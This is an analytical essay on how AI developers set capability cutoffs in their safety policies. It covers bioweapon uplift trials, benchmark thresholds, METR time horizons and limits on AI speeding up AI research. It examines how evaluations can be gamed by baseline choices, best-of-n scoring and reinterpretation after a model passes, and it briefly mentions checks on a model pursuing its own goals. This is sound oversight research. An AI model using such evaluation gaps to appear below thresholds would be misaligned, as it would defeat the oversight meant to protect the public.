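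Ho and Berg thought the decision "largely justified", even though they found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build such weapons. They argued that high scores on the existing tests don't show that models can do this, because the tests mostly leave out two obstacles that sceptics emphasise, which are skills learned only through hands-on practice and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg were unsure how much weight these objections deserve, so they agreed with Anthropic that nobody could rule the danger out.

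The policy gave no number for "sufficiently far away". Sonnet 4, at 1.70×, kept the lighter safeguards, so on Deloitte's updated rubric the cutoff in practice was somewhere between 1.70 and 2.53. Anthropic could have told readers the required margin in advance, for example that the whole 95% interval had to lie below 2.8. If ± is the standard deviation, that rule would have led to the same two decisions, because Sonnet 4's interval runs from about 1.2 to 2.5.

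### What has to stay secret

Anthropic withholds some of its cutoffs and results for these weapons because it considers them sensitive, though it shares the complete assessment with its outside testers. There is good reason to withhold some of this information. A rubric that lists the key steps and what a correct answer contains would help attackers, as would a breakdown of the steps on which the model is most reliable. The threat analysis may contain similar material, such as estimates of where most attackers fail.

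Publishing the highest possible score, the meaning of ±, or the definition of raw uplift wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Ho and Berg accept part of the argument for secrecy but doubt that it explains all the gaps. They also suggest that readers might put more trust in outside evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute, because the companies have an incentive to find low risk.

Anthropic was nonetheless the most open of the companies Ho and Berg examined. They found no clear cutoff for any individual biological test at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. They could spot the 125% problem at Anthropic because the company had published the numbers.

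### Two times, for experts

Six months later, Anthropic ran an uplift trial for a higher threshold, which concerned help to state weapons programmes. PhD-level experts had to write a detailed laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic decided in advance that it would see "an important signal" of growing capability if the uplift exceeded 2×, or if the protocols written with the model averaged fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18.

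The group with Opus 4.5 scored 66.8%, an uplift of 1.97×, and averaged 5.8 critical failures. The ratio implies a control score of about 34%, so the experts with the model would have reached the cutoff if they had scored one percentage point higher. Opus 4 had reached 1.82× in a similar trial and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.32×. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial. The extra time raised the control group's score too, so Anthropic compared each model with its own control group.

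In May, Anthropic could not rule out the lower threshold because a result about 10% below the cutoff of 2.8 was too close. In November, it concluded that Opus 4.5 had not crossed the higher threshold, even though a result was only 1.5% below the cutoff of 2. Part of the reason is that 2.8 marked the limit of acceptable risk, while 2 was only a warning sign. Anthropic called the cutoff of 2 highly conservative because a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. Still, it admitted that the case for ruling out the higher threshold was "less clear" than it would have liked. It said it might change the cutoff as it learned more, and that it had a limited understanding of state programmes and of how a model's abilities would translate into risk.

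Anthropic reported the original trial again in a risk report published in February 2026. The table of results gives 2.8× as the "ASL-3 threshold" and no longer mentions 5×. For Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, the table lists the score of Opus 4 because Anthropic had not repeated the trial. By then the company was giving ASL-3 safeguards to every model at least as capable as Opus 4, and it saved the expensive trials for weaker models that might not need them. The cutoff could therefore affect the safeguards only for those weaker models.

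### From paper to the laboratory

A trial in a real laboratory would address one of the sceptics' main objections. Anthropic ran a small one in 2024, in which eight people carried out basic, harmless procedures. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the trial showed no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people with only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many experts believed. It also said the trial was too small and the tasks too simple to be conclusive, and it helped to sponsor a larger study.

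In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a much larger randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In a real laboratory, 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks, and help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed the set.

This is better evidence than a graded essay, and it counts against the idea that those models turned beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is weaker evidence that the models gave no help at all. When few people finish a hard set of tasks, even a large uplift is difficult to detect. Suppose 5% of novices would finish without a model and each group has about 76 people. Around 4 people would finish in the control group and, at an uplift of 2.8×, around 11 in the group with a model. That difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

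Laboratory trials can also overstate or understate the danger, as Ho and Berg had warned the year before. They may overstate it if the tasks are too simple or if researchers supply equipment that an attacker would have to find. They may understate it because they are short and volunteers lack an attacker's determination.

The models in Hong and colleagues' trial were also more than half a year old when the results came out. Such delays were part of the "zone of ambiguity" that Anthropic described in biology. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act too, but its doubts left it with what it called a "weak external case". A company that is unsure can still add safeguards to its own model, but it is harder to ask a competitor to do the same based on an uplift of 2.53× with an interval that includes the cutoff.

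### "Significant", "meaningful" and "material"

Other companies describe nearly the same threshold without a number. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety compared the wording six of the Forum's members used in May 2025. The table below gives each member's main threshold for helping non-experts.

| Company | How much help | To whom | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "significantly assist" | People with a basic science or technical background | Online resources of 2023 |
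| OpenAI | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | "significantly assist", with a "substantial increase" in ability to cause mass casualties | A "low-resourced actor" | No baseline in the wording |
| Amazon | "material uplift" | A person who is not an expert in the subject | Other public research and tools |
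| Microsoft | "meaningful uplift" | A "medium-skilled actor" | No baseline in the wording |
| Meta | Enough to succeed at complex workflows | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Other existing resources |

OpenAI's threshold concerns whether novices can create a known biological or chemical threat. Google DeepMind's requires that the help substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event, which ties it more closely to the final harm. A model that made a novice much better at laboratory work might therefore meet OpenAI's wording before it met Google DeepMind's. Neither company gave a figure for "meaningful" or "substantial". The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have to use their own judgement about such words, which makes it hard to compare companies' verdicts. It proposes that developers agree on a definition.

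The baseline in the last column of the table matters as much as the adjectives. Suppose that each new model doubles what a novice can do with the tools already available, including the previous model. No model ever exceeds 2× when measured against current tools, but the third model reaches 8× when measured against the tools of the starting year. Fixing the baseline at a year such as 2021 or 2023 prevents this drift, but as the years pass, a new model can cross the threshold while adding nothing to what everybody already has.

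Anthropic's trial may not have used the baseline in its policy, which was the resources available in 2023. Anthropic doesn't mention restricting the control group to those resources in its account of the trial. If the internet had become more useful by 2025, the control group did better than a group in 2023 would have, and the uplift over the policy's baseline was higher than 2.53×.

Anthropic's current policy contains no uplift ratio for biology. The threshold it set out in February 2026 is still the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, but it now specifies weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The company wrote that its models under ASL-3 safeguards "potentially" met this description, but that it was highly uncertain. It rated the remaining risk with the safeguards in place as "very low but not negligible".

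In May 2026, Anthropic also reworded its higher threshold, for weapons of a new kind. The earlier version concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert support. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change, a model now crosses the threshold if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification. The new wording is more specific, but testers still have to decide what counts as replacing a specialist. When Anthropic later assessed Claude Sonnet 5, a model less capable than its best, it described the uplift to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons as "limited", and added that it was uncertain.

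## Half the tasks, or as good as an expert: cutoffs on test scores

Uplift trials are slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on tests that a model can take by itself. They compare the result, usually a pass rate, with a cutoff they chose beforehand. Anthropic published many of these cutoffs in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most are rule-out cutoffs, so a score above the cutoff only calls for more investigation.

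The table shows eight of the tests, with the reason Anthropic gave for each cutoff and the result for Opus 4.

| Test | Cutoff | Stated reason | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 hard software problems | Average pass rate above 50% | Stands for "a majority" of tasks in the capability threshold | 16.6 problems (40%) |
| Removing near-duplicate lines from a file | Success in 20% of trials | None | 15 of 46 trials (33%) |
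| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the capability out, above 80% rules it in | None | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1% | Average score of experts | Above the cutoff |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | At least as good as experts on more than 80% (27 questions) | Experts set the standard, but no reason for 80% | 17 questions |
| Speeding up the core routines of AI software | 4 to 100 times, depending on the version | None | 72.65 times in the best run, below the cutoff for the hard version |
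| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times on average | An expert's solution | 2.99 times |
| Unusual problems in biological engineering | On a par with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 41% | Weak evidence that little has changed | 45% |

These cutoffs have four origins: human performance, round fractions, the judgement of outside partners, and the scores of earlier models.

### As good as an expert

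A human baseline seems the least arbitrary of these cutoffs, because somebody measured it. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reported that experts averaged 22.1% on its virology questions, and Anthropic adopted that average as its cutoff. The score is low partly because of how the test is marked. Each question asks about several statements, and an answer is correct only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. If a question has five statements, an expert who judges each one correctly 75% of the time gets only 24% of the questions right. A model that judges each one correctly 85% of the time gets 44%, almost twice as many, although its advantage in knowledge is much smaller.

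Every Claude model in Anthropic's comparison beat the experts, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company had already released under its lighter safeguards. An expert score works as a cutoff only if anyone who matches it can also do an expert's work. Anthropic evidently did not think it could determine that from this test.

For the 33 questions on biological weapons, Anthropic used answers collected in the summer of 2024 from novices with science degrees, people with degrees in the subject, and experts with doctorates. It treated the model as a stand-in for a novice with the model's help. This assumes that the novice would do exactly as well as the model, without spoiling its good answers or catching its bad ones.

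This test compares the model with a human baseline on each question, but the cutoff is a round fraction, four fifths of the questions. Opus 4 did better than the experts on 17 of the 33 questions, just over half. If Anthropic had asked for a majority, as it did with the software problems, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and two older models would all have crossed the cutoff. Anthropic doesn't explain why it chose four fifths. It also rates the test's reliability as low, because people grade the answers by hand.

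Another test combines four sets of questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of laboratory skills. A model reaches the cutoff only if it matches people on all four. Opus 4 matched people on laboratory protocols, DNA sequences and cloning, but fell well short on reading scientific figures. Requiring all four makes sense if the model works alone, but less sense if it helps a person, who may be able to read the figures without it.

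For programming tasks, the baseline can be an expert's solution instead of a test score. An expert made the training code for a small language model run four times as fast, so Anthropic set the cutoff at an average speedup of four times. This compares the model with only one solution. A better expert, or the same one with another week, might have achieved a larger speedup, which would have made the cutoff higher.

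### Half, four fifths and a fifth

The 50% cutoff on software problems is the round fraction with the clearest explanation. Anthropic's capability threshold required a model to "reliably complete a majority" of the tasks that would take one of its entry-level engineers 2 to 8 hours, and a majority means more than half. But the test doesn't quite match the threshold. It includes problems estimated to take more than one hour, so some may take less than the threshold's two-hour minimum. A model could also average just over 50% by solving every problem about half the time, without completing any of them reliably.

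The task of removing near-duplicates from a file has two cutoffs. A trial succeeds if the model reaches an F1 score of 80%, and the model reaches the overall cutoff if 20% of its trials succeed. F1 combines the share of duplicates that the model found with the share of lines it marked as duplicates that really were. Anthropic chose the task because it takes clever design and repeated testing, but gives no reason for either number. The overall cutoff is presumably low because even occasional success makes it hard to argue that a model lacks the skill. The median F1 score for Opus 4 was 76.2%, so lowering the F1 cutoff from 80% to 76% would have raised its success rate from 33% to at least 50%.

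On the two long virology tasks, a score below 50% rules the capability out, a score above 80% rules it in, and anything between requires further evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Anthropic didn't state in the card whether one score above 80% is enough, only that the results increased its concern. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, both between the cutoffs. Anthropic noted that Sonnet 4 was below the rule-in cutoff, but these scores didn't rule the capability out either. The case for lighter safeguards on Sonnet 4 therefore had to come from other evidence, such as the uplift trial and the interviews with biosecurity experts.

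A cutoff such as 50% or 80% also assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of the work and matter about equally. A model that can do 80% of the steps towards making a pathogen may be of little use to an attacker who can't do an essential step among the remaining 20%, but very useful to one who already knows how to do all of those remaining steps.

Anthropic set the rule-out cutoff for a set of AI research tasks at a weighted average score of 0.6. It called the cutoff conservative and admitted that the line between weak and strong performance was subjective. Opus 4 scored 0.355, below the 0.440 scored by the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic suspected that Opus 4 scored lower partly because the prompts had been tuned for the older model. If so, the prompts also account for part of the gap between Opus 4's score and the cutoff.

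### Partners and earlier models

Outside partners, including the company Faculty.ai, helped Anthropic set a lower and an upper bound on the score for each of six computational biology tests. Specialists may know much better than a developer what a score means, but Anthropic does not give the partners' reasons, so readers have to take the bounds on trust. Both Claude 4 models scored clearly below the lower bound on four of the tests. On one of the other two, half of their outputs exceeded the lower bound. Anthropic gave less weight to some of the high scores because the model had found the answers in published papers or remembered them from training. Anthropic was concerned about the analysis of new pathogens, and looking up a known answer shows little about that ability.

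The test of unusual problems in biological engineering has no clear cutoff. A low score would suggest that a model can't help invent new weapons, but Anthropic didn't know what score to count as a pass. SecureBio had not finished measuring human performance and expected experts to score around 10%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already scored 41%, so Anthropic took a similar score from a new model as weak evidence against a large increase in ability.

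This assumes that the earlier model was safe and that small increases don't add up. Opus 4 scored four percentage points higher than its predecessor, and Anthropic counted the two scores as comparable. If each new model gained another four points and Anthropic compared it only with the one before, the score would pass 60% by the fifth release, though no model would look much better than the last. Anthropic warned of such a "frog-boiling effect" and did not treat the test as strong evidence.

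### The best attempt or the average one

Opus 4's score of 45% on that test is an average over several answers to each question. If Anthropic had let the model answer each question 30 times and kept the best answer, the score would have been 81%. Sonnet 4's would have risen from 37% to 74%. Both models would therefore have scored below any cutoff between 45% and 74% by the first method and above it by the second.

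Anthropic preferred the average because these answers are hard to check. An attacker with 30 proposed designs, one of them good, would not know which to use. A hacker, by contrast, can test a method on a copy of the target. In its cyber tests, which had no formal cutoff, Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. Under this generous rule, a model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt would solve a challenge 79% of the time.

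A best score below a rule-out cutoff is stronger evidence than a low average, but the best score is a weaker standard for a rule-in cutoff. Opus 4's 83% on the long virology task was the best of five attempts, so it doesn't show that the model would usually score above 80%.

Anthropic's programming tests show that the choice of which runs count can change whether a model reaches a cutoff. When the task was to speed up the training of a language model, both Claude 4 models beat the expert's fourfold speedup in their best runs, but not on average. The cutoff applied to the average, so both fell below it. When the task was to train a four-legged robot in simulation, one run by Opus 4 reached 1.25 times the cutoff, but most stayed well below it. For the test on core routines of AI software, Anthropic reported the best run as the headline result. A cutoff is therefore incomplete unless the developer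 states how many attempts the model gets and which ones count.

### How long a task can a model finish?

The software cutoff depends on how long its tasks would take a person. METR, the testing organisation, has turned task length into a measure. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the "50%-task-completion time horizon" (or 50% time horizon), which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the model is often several times faster than people at doing them.

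METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation finds this number. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the chance of success for any task length, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50%. The curve has the form

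odds of success = (H / t)^k

where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, t is the time a person needs, H is the 50% time horizon, and k describes how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the odds are 1, which means a 50% chance.

OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to METR figures that tdo (2025) relayed on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform*. An 80% chance means odds of 4, so the two figures give a k of about 0.8. The same curve puts GPT-5's 90% horizon at about 9 minutes and its 99% horizon at about half a minute. These last two figures are extrapolations that METR did not publish, but they show how much a demand for reliability shortens the horizon. Tasks would have to be nearly 300 times shorter for GPT-5's failure rate to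 fall from 50% to 1%.

The middle of the curve is also the easiest part to measure, because the curve is steepest there and a small error in the success rate barely changes the horizon. On GPT-5's curve, mistaking a 49% success rate for 50% shifts the horizon by about 5%, while mistaking 98% for 99%, where the curve is nearly flat, shifts it by a factor of 2.4. METR adds that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. With 100 tasks, a single broken one would account for the entire 1% failure rate allowed.

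A model with a 50% success rate can succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Whether a model meets a cutoff stated in hours depends on how reliably it must complete the tasks. Anthropic's threshold for software work covered tasks of 2 to 8 hours. GPT-5 was within that range at 50% reliability and far below it at 80%. The word "reliably" in Anthropic's threshold suggests the 80% standard, but its cutoff used 50%.

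### Longer tasks, rougher numbers

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Faisal does not give the success rate for these tasks. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same as GPT-5's, a horizon of 40 hours at 50% success would be just over 7 hours at 80%.

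At that pace, if a developer sets a cutoff at 8 hours when its best model has a horizon of 2 hours, a model should reach it in about seven months.

Measurement has also become harder. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than 8 hours and used estimates for the others. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the model could already do nearly everything in the test suite. In May, METR added a warning to its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update includes much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of the human times are still estimates.

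Errors in the human times matter less for forecasting the trend than for applying a cutoff, such as a rule that takes effect at exactly 8 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis under different assumptions and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. But if the human times were all too long or too short by about as much as one person differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Allowing for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

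Equal proportional increases in the time tasks take humans do not make them equally harder for models, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with length. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a developer raised a cutoff from 5 minutes to 20, it would look four times stricter but barely change which models pass.

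METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and a program can check the results. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how well their models do on work their own employees give them. Faisal reports that the writer and investor Ramez Naam puts the 80%-success horizon on this work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that METR-style horizons for the same models would be 33 and 41 times longer, though these ratios are rough because he inferred the longer horizons from other benchmark scores. Still, a gap that large means a model could pass a two-hour cutoff on METR's tasks and fall far short of it on everyday work at the company that built it.

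### After a model passes

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both passed the 20% cutoff for removing near-duplicates. Anthropic declared the test "saturated", meaning that it no longer separates models with the capability from those without it, and stopped treating it as valid for ruling anything out. It also called the virology questions with images saturated. By the time of Claude Opus 4.5, six months later, Anthropic had dropped the duplicates task and the 33 questions on biological weapons from its list of tests, added a set of bioinformatics tests, and kept the saturated virology questions.

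The more important result concerned AI research, where Anthropic's next capability threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 had "roughly reached" the scores it had set in advance for ruling out that ability. It nevertheless concluded that the model was below the threshold, partly because it had surveyed 18 employees who used the model heavily and none thought the model could replace such a researcher.

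Anthropic could be accused of changing the standard after the fact. A model reached the score the company had written down, and the company then relied on different evidence to reach the conclusion that let it carry on as before. If every test that a model passes turns out to have been too easy, no result can show that the model is dangerous.

Anthropic replied that its tests never measured the threshold itself. They contain short, well-defined tasks, so passing them doesn't show that a model can do a researcher's job, which involves keeping a project going for weeks, noticing what matters and working with other people. The company also pointed out that Opus 4.5 had only just reached the cutoffs.

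The reply is logically sound, and Anthropic had made a similar point six months earlier, when it wrote in the Claude 4 system card that scores above the cutoff for its AI research tasks "would require closer scrutiny". But it had not decided in advance what that scrutiny would involve or what result would count against the model. A survey of a company's own staff is a weak substitute for a fixed cutoff, even if the staff know the model well, because they have a stake in the answer. A score above the cutoff also removes a reason for confidence that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic acknowledged this when it wrote that confidently ruling out its thresholds was becoming increasingly difficult.

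The verdict mattered less than it might seem. The higher threshold required strong security, which Opus 4.5 already had, and a written argument that the model was unlikely to do serious harm by pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic had published such a report for Opus 4. For Opus 4.5 it made only a preliminary check, but said it could make at least as strong a case for the newer model. It also promised a full report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whatever the test scores. This partly answers the objection, because Anthropic gains nothing by explaining away a score if it takes the precaution anyway.

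Google DeepMind deals with the problem by setting an earlier cutoff. Its framework pairs each critical capability level, the point at which a model could pose a severe risk, with early-warning tests whose alert threshold a model should reach first. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google judged that the model was still below the critical level, but planned more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards. An alert therefore prompts action without proving that a model is dangerous, which makes it harder to dismiss as a false alarm. Someone still has to judge how far below the critical level to set the alert threshold.

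OpenAI based its September verdict on Astra partly on the browser attack, a demonstration much closer to the capability in the company's definition than a score on practice problems would have been. Such evidence is better for ruling a capability in than for ruling it out, because one success can show that the capability exists, while one failure shows much less.

METR's newest tests also rely more on human judgement. In one, models design evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers decide whether those evaluations would be useful in their own work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that none was. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. This test will be harder to saturate than a quiz, but the bar is the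 opinion of METR's staff, and another group of researchers could reasonably set it differently.

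## Twice the pace of progress: cutoffs for AI that speeds up AI research

Developers also set cutoffs on how much their models speed up AI research. Anthropic's cutoff is twice the earlier rate of progress, and OpenAI has one at five times its 2024 speed. Both companies fear a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, until new abilities arrive faster than people can check them. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its cutoff. Whether it was right depends on how it measures progress and which earlier period it uses for comparison.

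### Anthropic's two, three and five

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July, the company crosses its threshold if models could replace its whole research staff at a cost within a factor of 5, or if the pace of progress doubles and automated research is a plausible cause. The doubling, which Anthropic calls a "dramatic acceleration", counts even if the company only expects it, but the trend must also look likely to lead to even more acceleration.

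The baseline is the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations, whichever is higher. Requiring three generations prevents a single unusually good model from setting the baseline.

AI progress compounds, so doubling its pace squares the yearly gain instead of doubling it. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, so the effective scale of training grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two years of progress in one year is therefore a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain. An 18-fold gain, double the ordinary yearly gain, takes about 16 months at the ordinary pace, so achieving it in 12 would mean progress was only about 1.3 times as fast.

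If compute still grew threefold in the faster year, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain. At the old rate of threefold a year, algorithms would take three years to improve that much (3 × 3 × 3 = 27), so they would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.

The factor of 5 applies to cost. If a research staff costs $1 billion a year, models that could do all its work for $5 billion would meet the condition. Some limit on cost makes sense, because a company could not afford to run its research on models that cost a thousand times as much as people. But the exact factor may matter little if prices fall quickly. If the cost of running a given model fell tenfold in a year, a model that cost 50 times as much as people would meet the limit a year later, even with no improvement in its abilities.

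Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in March 2025 into two levels, one for automating entry-level research and one for a dramatic acceleration. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, so in April Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that it meant the rate of progress. Anthropic called version 3.1 a minor update on its website but wrote in the policy's changelog that it involved "some substantive changes".

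The July revision dealt with AI gains that only offset a slowdown from other causes. If slower growth in compute would have halved the pace of progress but AI tools restored it, the tools would have doubled progress compared with a world without them. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as crossed, because if the slowdown continued to offset the gains from AI, progress would stay at the same pace and no runaway acceleration would follow. Excluding this case fits the purpose of the threshold but also makes the threshold harder to cross. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

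Neither the policy nor its changelog gives a reason for the factor of two, the factor of five or the three generations.

### A fifth of the time

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, High, if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or if it causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks per generation in 2024. The faster pace must also be sustainable "for several months".

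If the baseline were ninefold growth a year, as in Anthropic's example, five times the pace would mean growth of 9^5, or about 59,000-fold, in a year. If "several" months means six, OpenAI would see two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace before it could confirm that a model had met this condition. OpenAI calls the speed-up a lagging indicator and the superhuman agent a leading one.

The companies' planned responses to reaching a cutoff differ as much as the cutoffs. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, complete logs of important AI development work, and risk reports with outside review. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not commit to following them on its own. An early cutoff with a mild response may be no more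 cautious than a late one with a severe response, so the cutoffs alone don't show which company is more careful.

A developer could derive a cutoff from OpenAI's stated worry that risks could emerge too quickly for its current oversight. Suppose a new model generation arrives every 20 weeks and safety testing takes 8 weeks. If development became more than 2.5 times as fast, each new model would arrive before testers had finished examining the last one. Neither company's framework contains a calculation like this.

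Google DeepMind also has separate critical levels for automating and for accelerating machine-learning research. The model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached, according to FutureSearch, which forecasts AI developments. In October, FutureSearch estimated a roughly 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report by the end of 2027 that it had crossed one of its alert thresholds for such research.

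### Faster researchers and faster progress

Researchers are only one input to AI progress, so doubling their output does not necessarily double the pace of progress. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate how much this raised a researcher's total output. The estimated gain from coding agents alone was above 2× in every model, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

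In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated the speed-up researchers would need to double the pace of progress. Because training compute also contributes to progress, algorithms would have to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra widened this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it are uncertain.

Finding better algorithms takes labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumed the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each. Doubling that rate without extra compute would then require four times the labour, and tripling it would require nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough guess for the speed-up needed now is about 10×.

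Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12× from internal models. This is close to Cotra's estimate, but such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, partly because earlier METR research had found that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. If Cotra's estimate is even roughly right, the pace of progress can double while every researcher still has a job, so a developer that waited for models able to replace them all would act too late.

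### Faster than what?

METR tried to measure the acceleration at Anthropic directly. Over eleven weeks from August to October 2026, its staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test results, compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

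Other ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index might have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

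METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

The choice of baseline could change the answer more than any of these adjustments. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models emerged. METR's baseline for Anthropic starts in March 2024, so nearly all of it falls in this faster period. If Anthropic's models had sped up by the same amount in 2024, their pace since October 2025 would be 1.9 × 1.9, or about 3.6 times the pace of the two years before April 2024. The baseline in version 3.0, "2018 – 2024 AI progress", covered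 a mostly slower period, which would have made the threshold easier to cross. Version 3.4 uses the fastest earlier period, which avoids attributing a jump to automated research when it had other causes.

Calling progress "twice as fast" also assumes that it has one pace before a certain date and another after it. Epoch AI tested several trend shapes, including a straight line with a bend, a quadratic curve and an exponential one. With a bent line, an analyst can divide the later slope by the earlier one. On a quadratic or exponential curve, the pace rises continuously, so the ratio depends on which dates the analyst compares.

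The figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind show how much the choice of index can matter. OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR used those data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown.

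A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported that its internal capability index was still rising at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. In late November, however, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

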